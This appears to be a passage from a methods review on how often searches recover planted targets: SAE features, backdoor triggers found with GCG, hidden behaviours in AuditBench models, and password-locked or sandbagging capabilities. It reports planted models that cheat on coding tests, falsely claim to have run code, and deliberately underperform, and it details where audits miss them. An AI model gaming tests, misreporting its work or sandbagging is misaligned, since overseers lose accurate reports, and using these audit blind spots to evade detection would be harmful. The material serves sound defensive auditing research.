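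Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) with five seeds per setting. The best, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. They also trained logistic regression probes, which are simple classifiers, using the correct answers, and these averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly at finding features. They choose one direction at a time, subtract its contribution from the input, and choose the next direction to fit what is left. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well, because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

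Perfect recovery was impossible in this benchmark because the SAEs had only 4,096 directions for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this mismatch because real models probably also have more features than any SAE has directions. It makes the recovery score harder to interpret, but a follow-up experiment shows how much of the shortfall came from the SAEs' small size and how much from the method.

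In Chanin's *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), the language model Claude ran experiments in a loop to raise SAE scores on SynthSAEBench. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, equalling the probes' score, and the matching score rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Chanin also trained 4,096 directions with the true feature activations supplied, and their matching score reached only about 0.87. The SAE's small size therefore accounts for about 0.13 of the original 0.22 gap between the best SAE and a perfect matching score, and the improved method closed another 0.06.

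One change was to start with a high limit on active directions and lower it during training, which had also worked in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier experiments where the limit was wrong. Another was to refine the activations over a few steps instead of computing them in one pass. Too many steps raised the explained variance but made the directions match the true features less closely. Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to this one benchmark, and the first tests on real language models were inconclusive. The new scores still show that the first experiment underestimated what an SAE could recover.

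The ranking of methods also differed between studies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark, TopK came closest to the true features and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka better than both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The two teams used different settings and different recovery scores, and either could explain the reversal.

### Two hundred runs without a full recovery

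*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result of this kind. The experiment was meant to show when an SAE stops recovering separate features and starts merging them, which a sparsity penalty can encourage. It comes from a published list of open problems about superposition, which specified the data, the training and the definition of success in advance.

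Plascencia planted 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active in one example out of 32, so about eight were active at a time. In some settings, a share of the features formed parent-child pairs, in which the child could be active only when its parent was. Each child was therefore active in only one example out of 1,024. The training set had 262,144 examples, so each child appeared about 256 times. The SAEs had an L1 penalty and either 256 or 512 directions. Each run took 200,000 steps and computed every gradient on the full training set.

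A run counted as a full recovery only if each of the 256 features had its own learned direction with a cosine of at least 0.95. This is strict, since a run that found 255 features would fail. Plascencia ran ten settings with 20 seeds each, and none of the 200 runs came close to full recovery. In the best setting, the average run found about nine features. Across all the runs, the SAEs found 215 of a possible 51,200, or 0.42%. They also did not merge pairs of features.

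A typical feature had a best cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting. That is well above the 0.34 expected by chance, so the SAEs had learned something about the features, but most of the directions were far off. The reconstruction was still almost perfect, explaining more than 99.8% of the variance in every setting.

The number of active directions helps explain this combination. The learned codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, counting every activation above a tiny threshold. In all ten settings, more than 64 directions were active on average. With more active directions than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct nearly any input from nearly any set of directions, so good reconstruction hardly depends on finding the right ones.

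### What each of Plascencia's tests rules out

With 20 failed restarts in a setting, the zero-success formula gives a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the chance that a run succeeds. Plascencia also reports a bound of 1.5% for all 200 runs together, but this applies to the average success rate over ten different settings. Within a setting, the final losses agreed to three decimal places, so more restarts of the same kind would probably add little.

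Over the last 4,000 steps, the loss changed by a median of 0.069%. At that rate, it would fall by only about 3% over another 200,000 steps. The largest change was 1.5%, which if sustained would cut the loss by more than half, so some runs may have been further from convergence than the median suggests. The reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand steps, while the sparsity penalty fell very slowly as the directions turned, so a plot of the reconstruction error alone would have shown a plateau almost from the start.

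Plascencia continued the 20 runs from one setting to 400,000 steps, twice the original number. The median best cosine rose from 0.727 to 0.729, and the number of features above 0.90 stayed at about 23. At that pace, the median would need another 22 million steps to reach 0.95, so gradual improvement is not a plausible route to recovery in this setting.

Computing each gradient on the full training set is unusual, so Plascencia repeated the setting with random batches of 4,096 examples. The median best cosine reached 0.739 after about 60,000 steps and then stayed there. The runs took 573 seconds instead of 36,546, about 1/64 of the time. The SAEs' failure to recover the features was therefore not due to the full-set gradients. But both versions used Adam with the same loss and starting points, so the test is little evidence about other search methods.

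The faster version made it practical to run the full grid of 165 combinations of penalty, SAE size and share of paired features, again with 20 seeds each. None of these 3,300 runs recovered the full set of features or merged a pair. With the best combination, runs found 4.6% of the features on average.

Changing the SAE's size had a much larger effect than training for longer:

| Change | Median best cosine | Features found |
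|---|---|---|
| Steps: 200,000 to 400,000 | 0.727 to 0.729 | About 0.4%, no clear change |
| Full-set gradients to random batches | 0.727 to 0.739 | 0.5% to 0.1% |
| Penalty: 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.572 to 0.727 | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| SAE size: 256 to 512 directions | 0.572 to 0.712 | 0.1% to 3.6% |

Chance alone cannot account for the last row, since doubling the number of random directions would raise the best cosine only from about 0.34 to 0.37, but 3.6% is still far from full recovery. The first two rows used a different penalty setting from the last, so the comparison between steps and size is not exact. It still supports trying larger SAEs next, because Conjecture's SAEs worked with eight times as many directions as features, and Plascencia stopped at twice as many.

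### What remains untested

Plascencia doubled the steps in only one of the ten settings, the one with the highest median cosine, so the other nine could still have been improving when training stopped. Since the whole grid took 29.5 GPU-hours with random batches, running it for twice as long would take about 59, a modest amount of compute for checking the other nine.

The 3,300 runs are also weaker evidence than 3,300 independent tests would be. In 1,100 of them, the SAE had only 128 directions for 256 features, so it could not have succeeded. The other 2,200 all searched for the same 256 directions, because Plascencia drew the feature dictionary once and used it throughout. Counted by separate planted targets, these runs are closer to one failure than to thousands. Testing a second and third random dictionary would provide more information about the method than running another thousand seeds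 on the first.

The most serious gap is that no method has been shown to recover this dictionary. TopK's success proved that the features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment could be found, and ConSDL's success proved the same for Choi and colleagues. Plascencia cites theoretical arguments that such features are recoverable in principle, but these don't prove that this dataset contains enough information to recover them. The natural next step would be to run TopK and ConSDL on the same data. If either found the features, we would know that the L1 SAEs had missed features that could be recovered from this dataset.

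The tests also do not separate a search failure from an objective failure. The usual explanation for an objective failure is that merging features lowers the penalty. That is doubtful here, because the SAEs merged nothing and also failed when all the features were independent. Plascencia mentions other possible causes, including the one-pass encoder, the limited sample and the path that training took.

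An experimenter could narrow these down by starting from the known answer. She would fix the SAE's directions at the true features, train only the encoder, and compare the loss with that of the original runs before letting the directions train too. She should train the encoder rather than use the true feature strengths, because a one-pass encoder may be unable to compute them.

The study establishes a narrower but still useful result. SAEs with an L1 penalty and up to 512 directions, trained with Adam from random starts, reliably failed to recover this dictionary even though they reconstructed its activations almost perfectly.

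### What reconstruction loss can certify

A low reconstruction loss certifies that the encoder and the learned directions together can rebuild the inputs. It doesn't certify that the directions are the features that produced them. Three of the experiments with equally common or mostly common features make this clear:

| SAE | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, 3,072 features (Choi and colleagues) | 66% | Average cosine of 0.98 |
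| BatchTopK, 3,200 features (Korznikov and colleagues) | About 67% | 3 features |
| L1 penalty, 256 features (Plascencia) | Above 99.8% | At most 3.6% of features |

The first two SAEs have nearly the same explained variance but opposite recovery results. The third has by far the best reconstruction but recovered very little. So explained variance, whether high or moderate, is not enough to determine whether an SAE has recovered the planted features.

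An SAE with the right feature directions can reconstruct an input perfectly and still get the features' strengths wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two features point in exactly opposite directions. If their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, they mostly cancel, leaving an activation of 0.2 in the first feature's direction. The SAE reconstructs this activation exactly by assigning a strength of 0.2 to the first feature and zero to the second, although both were strongly active. Cui and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when features are so rare that two are almost never active together, but that full recovery is not guaranteed otherwise.

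Korznikov and colleagues tested reconstruction on real language models with a control SAE that could hardly have learned the true features. They started each of its directions at random and forced it to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In their 2,304-dimensional space, a random direction has practically no chance of starting that close to a given feature. Yet one such SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one.

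Other common measures did not separate the constrained SAEs from the fully trained ones much better. In one, a language model describes what activates a direction and then uses the description to predict where else it will be active. The constrained SAEs scored about 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of whether changing an SAE's activations can edit a single fact, the constrained version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. Constrained versions of TopK also came close to the fully trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage on artificial data does not transfer. Their own results make this uncertain, because they show that a nearly random set of directions can score about as well on these measures as a good one.

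The loss can also settle long before the directions do. In one of their runs, the explained variance was 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found something similar when they varied the amount of data. They compared a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from a language model with SAEs trained on fewer. For one BatchTopK SAE, the reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million activations, but only 2% of its features closely matched a reference feature, compared with 29% at 50 million. An experimenter who doubled the data and checked only the reconstruction would have stopped too early.

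Comparing SAEs from different seeds is a better check, and it doesn't require knowing the true features. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the planted directions. If two seeds produce different directions, at least one has not found the true set. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every seed can converge to the same wrong directions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features, but they assume that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique. An experimenter can test both assumptions on planted features, but can't confirm either from a flat loss curve on a real model.

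## Recovering planted backdoors, hidden behaviours and locked capabilities

A planted feature is a direction, so cosine similarity can measure how close a search came to it. Backdoors, hidden behaviours and locked capabilities have no common scale like this. A search for a backdoor may return the exact trigger, a different phrase with the same effect, or only a hint of the trigger's subject. The experimenter has to decide which results count as recovery, and the same search can score close to 0 or close to 1 depending on that decision.

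### Backdoors: an input that works may not be the trigger

For the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in a language model. They picked 100 harmful outputs and trained the model to produce each one in response to any of ten triggers. Contestants received the model, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 using at most two GPU-days of computing.

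The winning team used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which starts from a string of tokens, uses gradients to pick promising token replacements, tries some of them, and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. The loss is low when the string makes the harmful output likely.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, compare several methods on the contest's two scores. Both use BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compares the model's output with the harmful one when the model receives a string that the search found. Recall compares the strings themselves with the true triggers:

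recall = average over true triggers y of [max over submitted strings x of BLEU(x, y)]

UAT and ARCA in the table are two other methods that swap tokens.

| Method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

A recall of 0.167 is little or no better than chance, because unrelated sentences also share some word sequences with the triggers. Maloyan and colleagues put the score for random sentences in the style of the known triggers at 0.14 to 0.17, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) puts it at about 0.14. The winning search could produce the harmful outputs almost every time, but it recovered almost nothing of the triggers.

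The two GCG rows show a search failure and an objective failure in the same experiment. The public version rarely found a string that worked. The winning team's version nearly always did, but recall barely improved because the loss does not distinguish the planted triggers from other strings that work. Starting the optimiser from the true triggers confirms this. On the practice models, it easily found better strings nearby, so the true triggers were not even local optima. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, where finding a better string took more steps, but the true triggers were still not consistently local optima.

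Maloyan attributes the gap between the two scores to the enormous number of possible triggers. That number alone could explain a failure to find any working string, but the search did find working strings. The problem is that many strings besides the planted ones also work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10³⁰ produced a given output, 10¹⁷ strings would work, and the organisers planted ten.

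Contestants tried several other objectives, and none isolated the true triggers. One team found that a search for one trigger converged much faster if it started from the known trigger for an unrelated output. The planted triggers therefore share something that the loss does not measure. An auditor with a suspect model has no known triggers to start from, so a recovery rate measured this way would not apply to her search.

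A working string is enough for a developer who only wants to know if any input can make a model produce a dangerous text. But the string is not evidence of a backdoor, because models may have such weaknesses without anyone having planted them. An auditor who wants to claim that there is a backdoor would have to run the same search on clean models and show that it does clearly worse there. She needs the trigger itself to filter it out of incoming text or to trace the poisoned examples in the training data.

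A low REASR can also be misleading. On a suspect model, the public version of GCG would have recovered almost nothing even if the model contained 1,000 backdoors and the auditor knew all the harmful outputs.

A criterion between these two is whether a person can recognise the trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted 12 backdoors in an image classifier, one of which made it label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Each search method generated 100 images meant to resemble the trigger and kept the ten with the lowest loss. People then chose which of eight pictures the images reminded them of. A rough likeness can pass this test, but a random guess is right one time in eight, and a real auditor has no list of options.

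### How many samples a leak requires

The backdoor scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues works without being given the harmful output. It samples text from the model and looks for leaked training data, so its budget is mainly the number of samples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, none of 512 samples contained a working trigger for the Harry Potter backdoor. The only related sample was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor because it responds to an obsessive tone and not to the subject alone.

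At a rate of one in 512, an auditor would need about 1,530 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one related text. But that rate is estimated from a single event, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, so the auditor could need anywhere from roughly 300 to 60,000 samples. For working triggers, only an upper limit on the rate is known, about 0.6%, so no sample size is known to be enough.

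An auditor would also have to notice the relevant text. The researchers used a language model to label the samples by their relation to the backdoor, which she could not do without knowing what the backdoor was. A clean model might also write one question about Harry Potter in 512 texts, so she would need samples from a control.

The paper's own method can narrow down the list. It fine-tunes a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then ranks other texts by how much the two models still differ. The Harry Potter question ranked second of 512. The texts ranked first and third were false leads, strings of numbers that were essentially noise.

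This method finds prompts related to a backdoor, but not the trigger itself. Two of the tested models had a backdoor that removed their safeguards when a prompt ended in an arbitrary memorised string. The highest-ranked prompts were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar topics. These showed what the backdoor affected, but the string could not have been worked out from them.

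### Hidden behaviours: naming what the model does

An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour often has neither a trigger nor an output to start from. She succeeds if she can name the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to measure how well such investigations work, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

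They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, through example conversations and through synthetic documents describing it. They also gave each model a weaker or a stronger form of further training that made it less likely to admit the behaviour when asked, for a total of 56 models.

The investigator is an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the target model, usually with the help of one extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens. It then lists ten predictions, and another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each model and tool, or 896 per tool.

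| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion has the target model continue a raw text outside the chat format. Sampling of user messages has it write what the user might say next. Prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. When the investigator had to write the prompts for these three tools itself, none of them did better than chat alone. The improvement came from the helper model, which produced a large and varied set of prompts at once.

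Success rates differed greatly between planting methods. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations of document-trained models with the weaker further training, and in 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models.

Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest of the four groups and 22.2% on the hardest, which consisted of the conversation-trained models with the stronger further training. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the model's activations helped somewhat on the easiest group but were slightly harmful on average after the stronger training. Like Szablewski and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend validating tools on many kinds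 of planted model.

Success rates also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Access to the Petri transcripts changed these figures to 37 and 41. The transcripts help with some behaviours and hinder with others, but a single overall rate would make them look slightly harmful.

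### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can turn up the right evidence without improving the investigation. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it tested the target model only about a third as often as when it had chat alone, and in half of the investigations with Petri summaries it used its tests to check ideas taken from Petri.

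In another case, the investigating agent had useful evidence from its tools but didn't follow it up. The model under investigation cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handles only the visible test cases. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. An experimenter should therefore measure recovery for the whole investigation, including the agent. If the main search finds nothing, reading the tools' raw output is an easy way to check for leads that the agent ignored.

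Some of the most impressive results come from models that the team had used to develop the tools. On one of these, a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation, success rose from one investigation in 16 with chat alone to eight with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with helper-written prefilling. Better evidence for the tools comes from the behaviour of favouring Anthropic researchers, which the team had not used in development. Sampling user messages with a helper identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while chat alone rarely identified it on either.

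The scoring rule is generous, since nine of the ten predictions can be wrong. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. Scoring each list of predictions against the other 13 behaviours would be an easy way to measure how often a list matches a behaviour the model doesn't have. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the same investigator to look for hidden preferences and counted only reports that named the specific preference, such as one for owls, and not reports that the model merely seemed biased.

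### Limited-parameter finetuning

Investigators can miss a behaviour because they never create the situation that brings it out. Kane and colleagues avoid having to find that situation. They train the suspect model to show a behaviour openly and measure how easily it learns, on the theory that a model which already has the behaviour in some situations needs less change. The procedure, called limited-parameter finetuning, has five steps:

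1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, typically for 100 steps, updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters.
3. Score how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts.
4. Divide this by the score after fine-tuning all the trainable parameters.
5. Repeat with a control, which can be a model without the behaviour or a set of examples of some other behaviour.

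The ratio in step 4 is the *recovered elicitability*:

R = score with fraction p / score with all trainable parameters

If the model scores 48 after training 5% of the parameters and 75 after training all of them, R is 0.64. If p is too small, neither the suspect model nor the control learns anything, and if p is too large, both learn the behaviour fully.

Kane and colleagues first tested the method on five planted models and their matched controls, all built on an 8-billion-parameter model. The planted models misbehaved only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers each, did not distinguish the planted models from the controls, but limited-parameter finetuning with p at 5% separated all five pairs.

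They then dropped the control models and trained each planted model on examples of all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the five models learned their own planted behaviour almost as fully as with all the parameters, but this was not true of the other behaviours. The exception was the model planted with laziness, which meant completing only part of a list. No model learned laziness well at 5%, including the one that already had it, so an auditor using this design would have wrongly cleared that model.

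The method also separated the seven AuditBench models that had passed the team's screening from their original model, most clearly when p was between 10% and 20%. The examples were related to the planted behaviours but did not match them. For the model that invents references about AI safety, the examples showed an assistant adding a wrong author to a reference it had been given. The method can therefore work when the auditor is somewhat wrong about the behaviour, though Kane and colleagues do not establish how wrong the auditor can be.

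Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, so the team also tried two natural cases. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. With 15–25% of the parameters, it learned this behaviour about as fully as with all of them, while two models without this tendency did not. Gemma also needed a smaller fraction to learn distress than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds.

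The other case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This agreement is encouraging but could have another explanation. Safety training probably does more to discourage a model from insulting users or promoting drugs than from exaggerating what it has done. The two control behaviours might therefore be harder to learn in any model, with or without a hidden tendency. Running the same three sets of examples on a model that does not make false claims about code would test this. For Gemma, the comparison with other models already helps to rule out this explanation.

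The method can only test an existing suspicion, because the auditor needs examples of the behaviour. It does not show when the behaviour appears, and its error rates are unknown. Before using it on a suspect model, the auditor should use behaviours planted for practice to set p and the smallest difference that counts.

### Locked capabilities: how much of the skill comes back

With a locked capability, the experimenter knows what skill to look for and wants to know whether a model that performs poorly could do better. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created test cases by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

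Performance with the password gives a known ceiling, so recovery can be a matter of degree:

share recovered = (accuracy after the search − accuracy without the password) / (accuracy with the password − accuracy without the password)

If a model scores 20% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after the search, the search has recovered three-quarters of the hidden skill.

Fine-tuning on a single correct worked answer often recovered most of the skill on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the subjects had different passwords.

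The quality of the examples limited the result. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, as the examples, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below their ceiling, and more examples did not close the gap. An evaluator who doubled the number of examples would have seen no change and might have mistaken that level for the model's true ability. This matters most for skills at which a model is better than the people or models available to demonstrate them.

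Reinforcement learning requires a way to recognise good answers, but no worked answers to train on. In one version, the locked model attempts 640 problems, the experimenter trains it on its 64 best answers, and the cycle repeats 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining errors in code, but only when the locked model's initial visible performance was good enough. The method did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at the task.

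Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. If the locked model solves one problem in 1,000, a round of 640 attempts has a 53% chance of containing no correct answer. Models trained to produce random tokens gave no correct answers to strengthen. The skill was present in every case, so these were search failures, but the reward curve would be just as flat for a model that had never had the skill.

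Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a recovery result depends on how the capability was locked as well as on the search. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Real hidden skills may also be less prominent inside a model than skills the experimenter has just trained into it.

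### Later methods and other locks

Fine-tuning has looked less reliable in some later tests. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares methods on versions of the Mistral language model with two kinds of lock: a password lock and circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal representations. The accuracies were:

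| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat model | Circuit breaking, base model | Circuit breaking, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Changes to attention heads, the paper's method | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

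On the password-locked chat model, an evaluator who used only fine-tuning would have measured 21.5%, while putting five examples in the prompt gave 51.4%. With circuit breaking, fine-tuning did better than prompting. The fine-tuning results also varied widely over five trials, so a single trial could have been much better or worse. The paper's method was the most consistent across the four models, but to estimate a model's ability well, an evaluator should try several methods and keep the highest score.

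Other recent methods graft activations from a model's honest state into its locked state. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports results as good as fine-tuning's, using about 40 pairs of honest and locked activations. For password-locked models, the honest activations come from running the model with the password. This can show that the skill is still there and can be reached from the locked state, but an auditor without the password would need another source of honest activations.

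*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) applies grafts to four kinds of lock in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every locked model kept its accuracy in the honest condition, so a failure to recover the skill could not mean that training had destroyed it. The grafts worked where the paper's account of the mechanism predicted they could.

### Scoring the models with nothing to find

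Recovering a skill is easier than deciding whether a model was hiding one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, of which two deliberately underperformed on some tests and three were benign. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly, catching one underperforming model but missing the other and wrongly flagging all three benign ones.

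The experimenter should report both the share of planted models that the search detects and the share of controls that it wrongly flags. The search would have scored one out of two on the planted models alone, while flagging every model without examining any would have scored two out of two. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute, because declaring all five models benign would have been right three times.

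In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but similar training sometimes also improved the benign ones. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. An improvement after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that a model was hiding a skill. The experimenter has to give unlocked controls the same training and compare the gains. If the suspect model and the controls all improve by eight percentage points, the improvement is no reason to suspect a lock.

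## Turning a recovery rate into a statement about the null result

A recovery rate measures how often a search finds planted targets. The experimenter still has to work out what this rate implies about the model in which the same search found nothing. An invented example shows how to do this.

Suppose she is looking for a hidden behaviour in a suspect language model. Her full search of 50 runs of 20,000 steps finds nothing. She also builds 80 planted models, each fine-tuned to have a different hidden behaviour. The strength of a plant is the percentage of a fixed set of test prompts on which the model shows its behaviour. Twenty plants have a strength of 1%, twenty 2%, twenty 4% and twenty 8%. She runs the full search once on each planted model and once on each of 20 unplanted controls, and it raises no false alarms on the controls.

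| Strength | Recovered | Recovery rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| 2 | 9 of 20 | 45% | 23% to 68% |
| 4 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 8 | 20 of 20 | 100% | at least 86% (one-sided) |

The intervals are wide because 20 plants is a small sample. If the true recovery rate were 46%, the search would still find 14 or more of the 20 plants 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, the search would find 14 or fewer just as often. With 80 plants at strength 4 and the same 70% recovery rate, the interval would narrow to about 59–80%.

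The search found all 20 plants at strength 8, but its recovery rate could still be as low as 86%, because the formula for failed restarts gives an upper limit of 14% on the miss rate. To support a recovery rate of at least 95%, she would need to find 59 plants out of 59.

### Why 20 restarts on one plant are not enough

She could have saved a lot of work by building one plant of strength 4 and restarting the search on it 20 times. If 14 of these runs had succeeded, she would also have had a rate of 70%, but it would be the success rate of a single run on one behaviour. A full search of 50 such runs would almost certainly find that behaviour, and she would know nothing about other behaviours.

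Repeating the full search 20 times on the same plant would be only slightly better. Some behaviours are easier to find than others, so the results of repeated searches on one plant tend to agree. If ρ is the correlation between two such results, m searches on each of k plants are worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate plants. With one plant, 20 searches and ρ = 0.5, this is 1.9. If the search always or never finds a given behaviour, ρ is 1 and the 20 searches are worth one plant.

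### The claim that the data allow

For strength 4, she can write: "A search of 50 runs of 20,000 steps each found no hidden behaviour in the suspect model. The same search recovers about 70% (95% interval 46% to 88%) of fine-tuned behaviours that appear on 4% of the test prompts."

The claim specifies a budget, a class of target and a strength, and omitting any one of them would make it misleading. A search of ten runs would have a lower recovery rate. Behaviours that a model picks up in ordinary training may be harder to find than those added by fine-tuning. At strength 1 the search misses nine plants in ten, so its null result is very weak evidence that behaviours that rare are absent.

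Strength also mattered in Feng and Stiller's planted-secret experiment, where 30 pairs of model and secret leaked in response to at least one of 4,096 prompts. The number of leaking prompts is a natural measure of strength. Because they had run every prompt, they could calculate exactly how often a random sample of 256 would miss every leak, which was 41% of the time on average. Their figures imply a recovery rate of about 20% for the 13 pairs with seven or fewer leaking prompts, and about 89% for the other 17.

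If 256 prompts drawn at random from the 4,096 produce no leak, the 95% upper bound still allows 46 leaking prompts in the full set. An auditor could therefore claim that leaking prompts are rare, but not that there are none.

### Updating the probability that the target exists

A recovery rate is the chance of finding a target that exists. Readers usually want to know how likely a target is to exist after a search has found nothing. That depends on both the recovery rate and how likely the target was to exist before the search.

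Imagine 200 suspect models, half of which have a hidden behaviour of strength 4. With a recovery rate of 70%, the search finds 70 of the 100 behaviours and misses 30. With no false alarms, it also finds nothing in the 100 clean models. That makes 130 null results, of which 30, or 23%, come from models that have the behaviour. In general, if π is the prior probability and r the recovery rate,

P(target exists, given a null) = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π).

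With a prior of 50%, the formula gives:

| Assumed recovery rate | Chance that the target exists |
|---|---|
| 70%, the observed rate at strength 4 | 23% |
| 46%, the lower end of its interval | 35% |
| 35%, if natural targets are half as findable as planted ones | 39% |
| 86%, the lower limit at strength 8 | 12% |
| 10%, the observed rate at strength 1 | 47% |

If she does not know how strong the target would be, she can spread the prior over several strengths. If she divides the 50% equally among the four strengths, the null result lowers the chance that a target exists to 30%. About half of that 30% comes from targets of strength 1, which the search was unlikely to find.

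The assumption in the third row can matter more than any number of further runs. Suppose she doubles the number of runs and the search recovers 17 of the 20 plants, or 85%. If natural targets are as likely to be found as planted ones, the chance that the target exists falls from 23% to 13%. If they are only half as likely to be found, it falls from 39% to 37%. In that case, even a search that found every plant would have a recovery rate of only 50% on natural targets, which leaves a 33% chance that the target exists, more than the 23% she started with under the more favourable assumption. At that point, building more realistic plants is a better use of her time than running the search for longer.

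A factor of one half is not especially pessimistic. In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, an investigator identified quirks planted during the model's original training at only about a quarter of the average rate for quirks.

False alarms have little effect on this calculation. Even a false-alarm rate of 13.9%, the upper limit after 20 clean controls, would raise the 23% only to 26%. They matter much more when the search finds something, because at the same rate there would be a 17% chance that the target was absent.

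### Injection and recovery in astronomy

Astronomers who search for planets around other stars have measured recovery rates on a much larger scale. When a planet passes in front of its star (a transit), the star dims slightly, and the dip repeats with every orbit. NASA's Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars over four years, and software searched the records for regular dips.

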